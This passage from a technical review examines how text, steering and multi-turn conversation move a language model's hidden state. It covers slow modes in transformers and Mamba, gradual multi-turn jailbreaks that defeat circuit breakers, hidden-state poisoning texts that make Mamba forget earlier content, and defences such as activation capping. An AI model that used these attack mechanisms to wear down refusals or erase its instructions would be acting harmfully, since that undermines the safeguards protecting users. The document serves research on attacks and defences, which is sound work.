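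Bhargava and colleagues also searched for short prompts that would force a language model to output a chosen next token. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, placing up to 10 tokens before passages from Wikipedia. They could force the passage's true next token in over 97% of 5,000 cases, and the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

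These rates are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They show that a low probability under ordinary text is little protection against chosen text. But forcing one token is much easier than reaching a given state, since a huge range of states make the same token the most likely one. The experiments didn't test whether the control lasted beyond that token.

### What sampling can establish

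*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) measures behaviour over whole conversations and needs no access to the model's internals. It scores each reply on a scale, such as formality from 0 to 1, and calls a score reachable if some sequence of user messages produces a reply within γ of it. The tolerance γ is necessary because there are only countably many conversations, so text can't hit every number on a continuous scale.

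Their method samples many conversations and records the scores. Suppose the scale has N bins, and a particular bin comes up with probability p in each sampled conversation. All m samples miss it with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any bin at least that common is no more than N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, one needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

Cheng and colleagues also require a minimum number of samples. A tolerance of 0.1 divides the formality scale into 10 bins, and it takes 528 conversations to be 95% sure of hitting every bin that comes up at least 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, however complicated. Repeating the procedure from many opening contexts gives an estimate of the controllable set, the scores reachable from nearly all of those contexts.

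In the formality task, the user asked for a story with a given score and then told the model how far off each attempt was. With instructions alone, none of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters covered the whole scale within five turns. When the first message also contained five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The models often overshot the target even when the user had given them their last score. Larger Qwen models did better, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed by about 0.25 on average after one turn, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random scores. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect, however, at producing strings of a requested length. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

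*Controllable AI* (2026) describes most of the scale as provably not reachable for Gemma3-4B with instructions alone, but its method shows only that a score is rare under the chosen way of sampling messages. Five examples made the whole scale reachable in the same model, and Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input could produce each requested score. Attackers don't sample at random. To be equally sure of finding an outcome that one conversation in a billion produces, the method would need over 5 billion conversations, whereas a search guided by gradients might find it quickly. An adversary might therefore control a model that ordinary requests fail to control.

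### Measuring how far text can push

The disagreement comes down to a quantity that neither the theorems nor these experiments provide, namely how far text can move the state along a chosen direction with a fixed number of tokens. Take a harmful request and let r₀ be the activation at its last token. Put up to k tokens of text p in front of it, let r(p) be the new activation at the same token, and let v be a direction of length one. The reach of text along v is

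Rₖ(v) = the maximum of v′(r(p) − r₀) over all texts p of at most k tokens

An experimenter would estimate this by searching for the best text at several lengths, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, then adding v directly to find the smallest push m that changes the model's behaviour. If Rₖ is well below m, text of that length can't push the state as far as steering did. If Rₖ is above m, text can push far enough, but the experimenter must still check whether the behaviour changes, because the text also moves the state in directions other than v.

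The comparison should include a refusal direction, a slow direction, a strongly amplified direction and a random direction as a baseline. If the accumulation view is right, the reach along the slow direction should keep growing with the number of tokens. If the amplification view is right, a few tokens should be enough along a direction for which m is small. Text that changes the behaviour without moving the state far along any of these directions would suggest a route that steering experiments miss.

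The search could fail even where a suitable text exists, so it needs a control. The experimenter could pick texts at random, record the direction and distance each one moves the state, and check that the search, without being given the texts, moves the state at least as far in those directions. If it does, a low Rₖ would be reasonable evidence that the limit comes from text rather than from the search.

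## Whether trained language models have slow directions

Slow directions clearly exist in the small networks that classify reviews. For large language models, most of the evidence concerns layer time, and much of it comes from two papers by Byung Gyu Chae of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.

### Slow modes across one layer

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics*, studied Pythia-410M, a transformer with 24 layers. The Jacobian in this study shows how a small change in the residual stream before one layer alters the stream after it, at the first eight tokens of a prompt. The stream has 1,024 numbers per token, so the Jacobian has 8,192 eigenvalues. For each eigenvalue ζ with a magnitude below one, Chae calculated a relaxation rate

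μ = −ln|ζ|

which is 1 divided by the time constant.

The sentiment networks had a few slow modes, clearly separated from many fast ones. In Pythia, the rates run continuously down towards zero. Chae describes the density of modes with rate μ near zero by a power law, μ^β, with β around −0.1. At β = −0.1, the number of modes with time constants above 1,000 layers is about 13% of the number with time constants above 100 layers. It would be 10% if β were zero.

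In *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, Chae repeated the measurement on Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers. In one middle layer, about 30% of the eigenvalues had rates between 0.0001 and 0.05, corresponding to time constants of 20 to 10,000 layers. As the text grew from 8 to 512 tokens, β settled near −0.17.

Chae takes these exponents as a sign that the models operate close to a critical point, where a system's responses are unusually strong and long-lasting. But a model need not be near a critical point to have a nearly flat density. If the eigenvalue magnitudes spread smoothly from below one to above it, their density is roughly constant in any narrow band, including the band just below one. Only the slight excess of very slow modes would need further explanation.

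The spectra also count every mode equally, whereas Chae's theory weights each mode by how strongly it couples to the rest of the system. The spectra therefore show how long modes persist, but not how strongly inputs drive them or how much they affect the output.

A time constant of 10,000 layers in a 48-layer model is an extrapolation. It describes how long a displacement would last if it went through the same layer repeatedly, but the next layer has a different Jacobian. Suppose one layer preserves the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has an eigenvalue of one, yet together they halve every displacement. Computing the Jacobian across several layers avoids this problem. Chae did this for Pythia and reports long-lasting responses over different numbers of layers, which is better evidence that some displacements persist through part of the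 network.

### What the residual connection builds in

Each layer adds its result to its input, so its Jacobian is

J = I + R

where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of what the layer computes. If R has an eigenvalue of −0.01, J has an eigenvalue of 0.99 in the same direction, and the time constant is about 100 layers. A layer can therefore make a direction slow simply by leaving it almost alone. On this reading, the slow modes are mostly a by-product of the architecture and reveal little about what the model has learned.

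Results from untrained models conflict on how common slow modes are before training. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the eigenvalues of OLMo 3 7B already clustered near one before training. In Pythia-410M, Chae found relatively few slow modes before training and more afterwards. The two studies used different models and methods. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged each layer's Jacobian over many passages, which can cancel the parts of R that vary between passages and leave J closer to the identity. Farid found that pushes grew in untrained Pythia models, which also suggests that R can be large there. The residual connection thus favours slow modes but doesn't fix their number, which training may raise or lower.

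Chae allows that the exponent may be the same before and after training, in which case it can't be evidence of anything learned. Chae also tracked the memory self-energy, which in the theory is an average of 1/μ weighted by each mode's coupling. It peaked early in training and then fell. But when so many rates lie near zero, a few of the slowest modes can dominate this average.

A direction that the layers barely change could still be useful to an attacker. A push along it reaches the last layer almost intact and may change the scores of the possible next tokens there. But the layers in between make little use of the push, so it is unlikely to change how the model interprets a request.

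### Slow patterns in the data

Training could also make a model preserve certain directions because they carry useful information. In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) tested this on small six-layer transformers trained to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences, where each symbol depended only on the one before it. The process that generates such a sequence has its own slow and fast modes, given by the eigenvectors of its table of transition probabilities. A slow mode is a pattern that still helps to predict symbols many steps later.

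The researchers pushed the input at the first position by the same amount along each of these modes. After every layer, they measured the angle between the pushed and unpushed states at that position, so this experiment also concerns layer time. For comparison, they trained a network that has no attention and so processes each symbol separately.

When correlations in the data were long, the transformer's decay lengths ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 layers, compared with 1.8 to 2.3 for the network without attention. When correlations were short, the transformer's decay lengths ranged only from 0.6 to 1.4 layers and were instead shorter than the other network's for every mode with reliable estimates in both.

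This suggests that a transformer learns to keep displacements for longer when a long memory helps predict the data. It is weaker evidence that the transformer preserves the slow modes in particular. When the data had long correlations, the slowest mode lasted longest, at 6.8 layers, but a much faster one, with an eigenvalue of 0.14, lasted 6.6, and the correlation between eigenvalue and decay length was only 0.44. Haggi-Mani and Rish point out that a pattern in the data excites a mixture of the network's own modes, so a direction that is slow in the data may not be slow in the network.

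Their measure, 1 minus the cosine of the angle, is proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small, so the angle fades half as fast as the decay lengths suggest. The angle can also shrink because the residual stream grows, even if the push stays the same size.

### From layers to tokens

None of these measurements shows that a push at one token affects many later ones. Chae's Jacobians cover up to 512 tokens at once, but their eigenvalues depend only on how each token's state affects that same token's state in the next layer. This is because later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so all the entries for such influence are zero. Chae proves this result in the Mamba paper and notes that it holds for transformers too.

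In a simple example, two tokens each hold one number. A layer multiplies both numbers by a, then adds b times the first token's old number to the second. Both eigenvalues equal a, whatever b is. If a is 0.99 and b is zero, both modes are slow, but a push to the first token never reaches the second. If a is 0.1 and b is 10, neither mode is slow, but the second token receives a push ten times as large as the original. Longer texts therefore give Chae more eigenvalues of the same kind, but no information about longer memory.

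In a transformer, information moves from one token to a later one only through attention, and each move also takes it up a layer. In a 24-layer model, a displacement can make at most 24 moves before it has to pass through the text. It can't decay gradually over a thousand small steps, as it can in a recurrent network, so any effect a thousand tokens later depends on attention linking distant tokens directly.

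### Mamba's variable decay rates

Mamba does carry a memory from token to token, so it has decay rates in token time. For one mode m of the memory, the update is

m(t) = e^(−Δ(t)·a) · m(t−1) + new input

Training fixes the intrinsic rate a, while the model calculates the step size Δ(t) from the text as it reads. The effective rate at each token is Δ times a. With an intrinsic rate of 0.5, for example:

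| Step size Δ | Effective rate | Left after one token | Time constant, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 1 |

Over a passage the factors multiply, so the share left is e^(−a × the sum of the step sizes). After 100 tokens with Δ = 0.01, 61% of a displacement remains. A single token with Δ = 2 then reduces it to 22% of its original size. A direction in Mamba's memory therefore has no single time constant, because how long a displacement lasts depends on the text that follows it. An attacker who writes that text may be able to preserve the memory or erase it.

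In one layer of Mamba-370M, Chae found effective rates from about 10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁴. The density of modes was roughly level between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², which corresponds to time constants of 100 to 100,000 tokens. This is the most direct evidence of slow modes in token time in a trained language model. Mamba's designers built it to hold information over long texts, so slow modes aren't surprising, and Chae didn't measure an untrained Mamba for comparison. Each rate also applies only at a single token, so a mode with a time constant of 100,000 tokens at one point in a text may lose most of its content a few words later.

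Slow decay doesn't automatically make accumulation easier either. Mamba's update comes from running a continuous-time equation for a time Δ, so a short step also gives the token less time to write to the memory. If each token adds Δ times b, the total from a steady push levels off at

Δb / (1 − e^(−Δa))

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the limit is 2.05 for Δ = 0.1 and 2.01 for Δ = 0.01. With the smaller step, each contribution lasts ten times as long but is a tenth as large, so the limit hardly changes. An attacker can build up a much larger displacement only in a mode with a low intrinsic rate or strong input coupling.

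### Divergence during generation

Transformers have no such rates to read off, so researchers have compared pairs of runs that start almost identically. The standard measure for this is the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of a tiny difference δ over a long time t:

(1/t) · ln(|δ(t)| / |δ(0)|)

If the largest exponent is negative, small differences die out, and if it is only just below zero, some of them die out slowly.

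Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate the exponent in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that always chose the most likely next token. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the distance between the two stayed small, and sometimes shrank, until the first differing token produced the kind of jump described earlier. An exponential curve generally fitted this pattern poorly, and they concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent.

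Suppose two runs start 10⁻⁶ apart, keep that distance for 200 tokens and then jump to a distance of 1. The formula gives a growth rate of 0.07 per token. If they start 10⁻⁹ apart and make the same jump at the same token, it gives 0.10 for the same model. Stopping one token earlier gives zero in both cases. The estimate depends on the starting distance and the length of the run, so it isn't a property of the model.

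Jaca and colleagues therefore also counted the tokens until the two runs first chose different tokens. This count is well defined, but it depends on how soon the text brings the model near a tie between possible next tokens, as well as on how long the push lasts.

They then let each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. With very short windows (but longer than one token), the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows they never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed. With long windows they diverged again, but later. If a slow mode had carried the push forward strongly enough, the runs should have diverged even after the prompt had left the window. The push seems to have lasted mainly because the model could still attend to the prompt. But the pushes were random, so the test may have missed a few unusually slow directions.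 The pushes were also smaller than the rounding step for typical activations, and rounding may have caused some of the differences.

The experiments in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* avoid the jumps by feeding back the average embedding of the possible next tokens. The prompt stays fixed and each new embedding replaces the last, so the state keeps the same size and the Jacobian from one step to the next has eigenvalues. It is the product of three factors:

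(1/T) · Σ · J(net)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the tokens. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under those probabilities, and J(net) is the Jacobian of the network itself. For two possible tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p and embeddings a distance of 1 apart, the product of the first two factors is p(1 − p)/T. At T = 0.1, this is 2.5 if the tokens are tied, but only 0.0005 if their scores differ by 1. As T approaches zero, the product approaches zero everywhere except at ties, where it grows without bound. The zero-temperature limit corresponds to always choosing the most likely token, as in the runs of Jaca and colleagues.

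The exponents can be estimated at intermediate temperatures. On one grid of temperatures and steering strengths for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the settings were chaotic, meaning that small differences grew. In most of the others, the model settled into a repeating loop of text. Slow directions appear at the edges of the regions with a stable loop. When a loop is about to vanish, an eigenvalue for one full pass around it reaches one. Just beyond that point, the state stays for a while near where the loop used to be. Forecasts based on the model's derivatives predicted how long it stays there to within one pass in 42 of 48 cases. A slow direction in this system can therefore depend on the steering strength as well as on the trained weights.

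The same experiments show that a single step can be misleading. The greatest stretching in one step gives an upper limit on the exponent, but this limit was positive for both chaotic and repeating settings. In a sample of 24 settings, limits based on one, two or four steps had the right sign in only 13, while limits based on products of 16 Jacobians had the right sign in 22. The slow modes of a single layer may be misleading in a similar way. Ordinary generation also differs from the system in these experiments, because its context grows and earlier tokens stay available.

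### Comparing slow, fast and random directions

Comparing the effects of equal pushes along slow, fast and random directions in a trained language model over many tokens would settle the matter. None of these studies makes that comparison. Haggi-Mani and Rish came closest, but they followed the pushes through layers rather than over tokens and did not test random directions.

The experimenter should have the model read a fixed text, so that a push can't change the tokens that follow. For a push of length one along v at a middle layer, let gₖ(v) be the size of the resulting change at the last layer k tokens later. It is best to measure the change at the last layer because the push can reach later tokens only through the layers above the one pushed. For a slow direction, gₖ falls little between, say, k = 10 and k = 1,000. A fast, amplified direction has a large effect within a few tokens, but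 the effect soon fades. The random directions should ideally be differences between ordinary activations, since the model hardly uses large parts of the activation space. The experimenter should choose all the directions on one set of texts and test them on another, so that a lucky choice isn't mistaken for a real effect.

An experiment should apply the same total energy along each direction in two ways, as one push of size 1 and as 100 pushes of size 0.1 at successive tokens. If the effect of a push decays with a time constant of 100 tokens, the 100 small pushes together have 6.3 times the immediate effect of the single push. If the effect halves with every token, they have only 0.2 times that effect. The accumulation view predicts that splitting the push helps along slow directions but not along fast ones. The amplification view predicts that a single push along an amplified direction does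 at least as well as any other push or series of pushes with the same total energy.

Two controls would show where any slow decay comes from. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the slowness is due to the architecture. Blocking attention to the pushed tokens after a short delay, as in the test proposed for many-shot examples, would show how much of the effect persists without further attention to those tokens.

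Finally, the experimenter should let the model write freely after each kind of push and record how often the push changes an important decision, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. If pushes along slow directions last longer than the others on fixed text but change no more decisions than random pushes, then slow directions are real but of little use to an attacker. If they change more decisions with the same energy, the next step is to test whether text can push the model along those directions.

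## Whether a push lasts from one turn to the next

An attacker who spreads an attack over a conversation needs the effect of one message to last until the next. Mamba can carry that effect in its memory, but a transformer has only the transcript and the keys and values computed from it. A direction would be slow on the scale of turns if the state, once displaced along it, returned to normal only gradually after the messages that displaced it stopped.

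### Drift away from the usual assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model's state moves from its usual role as an assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five versions of the character's instructions, and another AI model judged whether the answers were in character. For each character, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the tokens of the in-character answers, which gave a vector for that character. The Assistant Axis is the same average for the model's ordinary answers, minus the mean of the vectors for characters the model had fully taken on.

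Position on this axis affects behaviour. Instructions to adopt a harmful persona produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, and pushing the state towards the assistant end reduced that rate substantially. (Lu and colleagues also used the axis for a defence, activation capping.)

To look for drift, they had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The state stayed in the assistant's range when the topic was coding or writing. It moved far from that range in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened for all three models and with all three simulated users, none of which was attempting a jailbreak.

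The user kept pushing throughout, so the drift in these curves may not be accumulation. A state with no memory would also drift if the messages became more intense from turn to turn.

### What the latest message explains

To test this, Lu and colleagues used an embedding model to turn 15,000 user messages into vectors. They then fitted a linear model to predict, from each message, the next reply's position on the axis and its change in position since the previous reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change.

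If the state were a running total, each message would add its own amount, so it should predict the change in position well and the position itself poorly. The observed pattern is the reverse, which fits better with a model that has no memory, where the position depends only on the latest message and some noise. If the latest message explains 65% of the variance in position in such a model, and the scores of consecutive messages correlate at 0.55, it explains only about 10% of the variance in the change, because the change depends just as much on the message before.

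The regression still can't rule out a persistent state, because the simulated user wrote each message in response to the model. If a reply had drifted, the next message would probably reflect that, and an effect that began in the earlier state would look like an effect of the message. Adding the previous position as a second predictor would help, but sending the same message after different histories would be better.

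Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 characters with ten harmless questions, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 (15% to 27% of the variance). But the instruction to play the character was still in the conversation, so it could have caused both the first displacement and the later harmful answers. Distance also doesn't fully predict harmful answers, since "demon" led to more of them than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant end. First-turn position is a useful warning sign, but this experiment doesn't show that the displacement itself lasted.

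### How fast behaviour returns

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, estimated how drift changes from turn to turn. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. Their measure D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In one task, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while scripted user messages increasingly conflicted with those rules. They then fitted

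ΔD = a + bD

where ΔD is the change in D by the next turn. The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. Rearranging the equation gives

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b)(D(t) − D*)

so 1 + b acts as an eigenvalue, with one turn as the step. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432. This puts the equilibrium at 20.4 and the eigenvalue at −0.43, which means that a deviation changes sign each turn and has a time constant of 1.2 turns.

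When the user restated the rules at turns 3 and 6, the fitted equilibrium fell to 17.6. Dongre and colleagues conclude that reminders move the equilibrium, but in this fit b was −2.444, so the eigenvalue was −1.44. A deviation would grow by 44% per turn, and the model would never settle at 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, reminders raised the fitted equilibrium from 14.8 to 15.7. The evidence for reminders is stronger in a second task, where the models played customers of shops and airlines and reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models tested.

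The short time constants are weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If D were pure noise around a fixed level, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fit would have a slope of −1 and explain half the variance. Without reminders, the slopes for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 were −1.05 and −0.96, and each fit explained 49% of the variance. A safer conclusion is that these conversations show no detectable memory in D. The reported rank correlations also suggest that each fit used only seven points, one for each turn-to-turn change across eight turns.

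A time constant of 100 turns could easily go undetected in such short conversations. Because D measures outputs, the internal state could also move a long way without changing D. And a scripted user is a poor stand-in for an attacker who chooses each message to add to the effect of the last.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) used a simpler measure in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They recorded whether each reply contained a given behaviour, such as a refusal or a factual error, then estimated the probability that the behaviour continues once present and the probability that it stays absent once absent. In a two-state Markov chain, these probabilities add up to 1 + λ, where λ is the eigenvalue that determines how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. If each reply were independent of the previous one, λ would be zero. Averaged over three open models, λ was 0.57 and 0.59 on two sets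 of requests that test refusal, and 0.12 to 0.13 for factual errors.

With λ = 0.58, the model's chance of refusing in the next turn differs by 58 percentage points between a conversation where it has just refused and one where it has just complied. Five turns after that refusal or compliance, the difference is 7 points.

Even this probably overstates the memory, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so two refusals in a row may only reflect two similar harmful requests. When they shuffled the questions, most of the carryover disappeared. They also compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after different preceding behaviour. From the probabilities they report, λ was 0.17 and 0.05 for the two refusal sets. It was above zero in all six datasets, so some carryover seems real, but it is small. The model's behaviour two or three turns back also had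 some influence, which a chain with one-turn memory leaves out.

Simhi and colleagues also looked at the hidden state at the first token of each answer. When the behaviour changed between turns, the state rotated on average 77% of the angle between the typical states for "present" and "absent". They interpret the remaining 23% as a trace of the earlier state. It could also arise because behaviour changes most often on borderline questions, whose states lie between the two typical ones anyway.

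Instructions can last longer. *StateWise* (2026) covers conversations in which users add and withdraw rules for the model to follow. The baseline model's score for continuing to follow the rules fell from 0.887 to 0.653 over eight turns. It lost about 4% of its value per turn, which gives a time constant of 23 turns. After a user changed the rules, the model relapsed 9% to 13% of the time, with no trend over later turns.

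| What the researchers measured | Eigenvalue or factor per turn | Time constant, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | 1.2 |
| The same, with reminders | −1.44 | none, deviations grow |
| Divergence from GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Refusal, similar questions in sequence | 0.57 to 0.59 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Refusal, same question after different behaviour | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
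| Continuing to follow rules | 0.96 | 23 |

The last row may only show how old text loses influence as a conversation grows, rather than the slow direction it resembles, because the model could still reread the rules in the transcript.

### The same reply after different histories

Unlike the conversations above, those in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) were attacks. They started with innocuous questions and escalated gradually, building on the model's own replies. Automated versions succeeded 64% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 54% of the time against a copy with circuit breakers, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. In earlier tests, single-turn attacks on the protected copy had succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average.

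The researchers then took five successful conversations and kept each one's final harmful reply fixed while changing the text before it. They had trained classifiers on single-turn examples to tell harmful from harmless replies by their hidden states, and these were over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. The classifiers labelled many more of the reply's tokens as harmful when it followed a direct harmful request than when it followed the gradual conversation. The share of tokens labelled harmful tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the earlier turns.

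The accumulation view predicts this, and it resembles the drift that Chen and colleagues saw in many-shot attacks. But most of the fall usually came from restoring a single earlier turn, so the effect didn't build up steadily across turns. The classifiers' training data also contained no long conversations, and a "harmless" label may partly mean that a conversation is unlike the harmful training examples.

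Pasting the whole history into one user message gave nearly the same hidden states, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having gone through the conversation turn by turn, or on its earlier replies being marked as its own. Hiding the model's earlier replies from its final reply made the states look more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others, where the user's messages probably caused most of the effect.

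If the transcript carries the effect, an old message may matter as much as a recent one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using ordinary tasks that a user reveals piece by piece. They chose 237 conversations in which a model did worse than when it received the whole task at once. In each, they replaced one earlier assistant reply with a neutral acknowledgement, replayed the user's recorded messages and had the model write its later replies again. On average, 58% of the replacements left the final score unchanged, 32% improved it and 11% lowered it.

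The effect of replacing a reply had almost no relation to the reply's distance from the final message (a rank correlation of −0.005). If the state decayed, recent replies would have more influence. However, replacing an early reply also changes more of the later ones, which could hide some decay. The results were also noisy. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 came out the same way in all three runs. Still, the pattern suggests that a few replies matter for as long as they stay in the transcript.

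### After steering stops

Activation steering tests persistence more cleanly, because an experimenter can switch it off. The results seem to conflict at first. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that changing the activations at one token had little effect on the internal state at the next, and concludes that steering must continue throughout generation. But Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply. They tested four models on five tasks, including two in which the steering was meant to change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

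Both results can be right if the push changes the text. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Once that word is in the context, the model doesn't need a displaced state to continue the refusal. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't distinguish this from a lasting internal state. The pushed token's keys and values also stay in the cache during the reply, so they could also sustain the refusal. An experimenter could separate the effect of the text from that of the cache by keeping the first few generated words, rebuilding the cache without the push, and letting the model continue. If the behaviour stayed the same, the text alone would be enough to sustain it.

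Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that an internal change can affect later steps. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Then they altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the written token. The main model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in the first version of the task and 91% in the second. When it continued writing on its own in the second version, it stayed on the altered path in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. The model writes each new state into the text and can read it there, which explains why the effect did not decay.

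Ordinary steering vectors behaved differently. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it only a little later, the effect on the task disappeared, so the push hadn't become self-sustaining. The experiment tested persistence across layers rather than turns, but it suggests that a brief push is most likely to last when it changes what the model writes.

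### Text that erases a memory

How long Mamba's memory lasts depends on the text that follows. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) exploited this with short texts in which every token shrinks the old memory. They searched for such texts and found a six-token one that left the first layer's memory almost the same whether or not a longer passage had come before it.

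To test whether Mamba-2.8B forgets, the researchers gave it the abstract of a scientific paper, a short hostile text, six unrelated abstracts and then true-or-false questions about the first abstract. They scored the answers from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Mamba-2.8B scored 0.24 without a hostile text and averaged 0.09 across seven hostile texts, each used separately, a drop of 62%. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, never scored below 0.98.

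The drop looks smaller in plain accuracy, because Mamba did only slightly better than guessing to begin with. Five of the texts lowered its accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the effects of the other two weren't statistically significant. In a larger set of texts, one that described the earlier content as safely stored caused a drop of 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a matching text that described it as deleted. This suggests that the model wasn't simply following a request to forget.

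Overwriting the first layer doesn't fully explain the damage. Most of the texts that the researchers optimised to overwrite it did less damage than the texts in ordinary language. The damage correlated much more strongly with unusually large activations in the middle layers.

Models that combine Mamba layers with attention gave mixed results. The seven texts had almost no effect on Jamba-1.7-Mini, perhaps because its attention layers could recover what the Mamba layers had lost. Nemotron-3-Nano fell from 0.89 to 0.68 with one text but did slightly better with the rest. A separate optimised text reduced Jamba to guessing, but it did the same to Pythia-2.8B, a pure transformer, so that failure isn't specific to recurrent memory.

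An attacker might use a memory-erasing text to make the model lose its earlier instructions. The same text would erase any displacement the attacker had built up over previous turns, so the attack doesn't combine well with slow accumulation. Le Mercier and colleagues tested retrieval within single prompts and didn't measure memory across a conversation.

### Push, return to neutral and measure

To test persistence directly, an experimenter would push the state for a few turns, return to neutral conversation and measure how much of the shift remains. This would require pairs of conversations. In one, the first five user messages push the model along a chosen direction, such as away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. The other starts with five neutral messages of the same length. Both then continue with the same k neutral exchanges, in which the experimenter supplies both the user's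 messages and the model's replies, and end with the same request.

Let d(k) be the average difference between the two states along the pushed direction, at the last token of that request. The share that remains is d(k)/d(0). If this share shrinks by a constant factor per turn, that factor is the eigenvalue, with time measured in turns. k should run to at least 50, because a slow direction and a small permanent effect look alike over eight turns.

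The experimenter should also record how often the model complies with a harmful final request. Suppose the push raises compliance from 5% to 55%. If each neutral turn multiplies that increase by 0.58, compliance will be down to about 8% after five turns. If the factor is 0.96, it will still be about 46%. A hundred conversations of each kind would be enough to tell these two cases apart.

The experimenter could let the model write its own replies during the neutral exchanges and compare the result with that from fixed replies, to measure how much the model's own text prolongs the push. The experimenter could also block attention to the pushing turns at the final request, as in the test proposed for many-shot examples, to see whether any of the effect reaches the request through the neutral turns. In Mamba, the experimenter could copy the memory from the pushed conversation into the neutral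 one just before the request.

The same setup can test for path dependence, meaning that the model's state depends on earlier messages as well as the latest one. The user's messages would increase in intensity step by step, then decrease through the same levels. If only the latest message mattered, each level would produce the same state on the way up and on the way down, so the area between the rising and falling curves would be zero. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses this area to measure path dependence in an agent with a simulated mood. The area was zero when the agent stored no mood, 4.4 with simple persistence and 21.2 with the most inertia. The researchers had added the mood as a separate module, so these figures don't show that language models themselves have such inertia.

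In a conversation, the way down always has a longer context than the way up, and Kim and colleagues found that length alone can weaken safety behaviour. The experimenter would therefore need a control that replaces the way up with equally long neutral messages, so that each message on the way down arrives after the same length of context.

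## Defences that act on the hidden state

When an attacker pushes a model's hidden state towards harmful behaviour, a defender can measure that state and push it back. The defender often has better access, since whoever runs the model can read and change its activations even when the attacker can only send text. But a defence against slow accumulation might do nothing about a small push that the model amplifies, so the design of a defence depends on how the defender thinks attacks work.

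One early approach was to train models to withstand pushes. In latent adversarial training, which researchers applied to language models from about 2024, each training step works on the problem

min over θ of the max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, h for its activations, and L for a loss that is high when the model behaves badly. The inner search finds the most damaging push δ of length at most ε, and the training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Because the push is limited in size, the search favours directions that the later layers amplify. It can also cover displacements that build up gradually, as long as their total length stays below ε. In the earlier comparison with forced openings, the one model with this training resisted the text attack but not steering. An attacker with white-box access can use pushes longer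 than ε.

Circuit breakers, from the same period, also fine-tune the model. Many later defences leave the weights alone and monitor or change the hidden state while the model generates.

### A floor under one direction

The simplest of these is activation capping, which Lu and colleagues built on the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's ordinary answers from its answers in character. Let v be that direction, scaled to length one, and let τ be a threshold. At each chosen layer, the rule is

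h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

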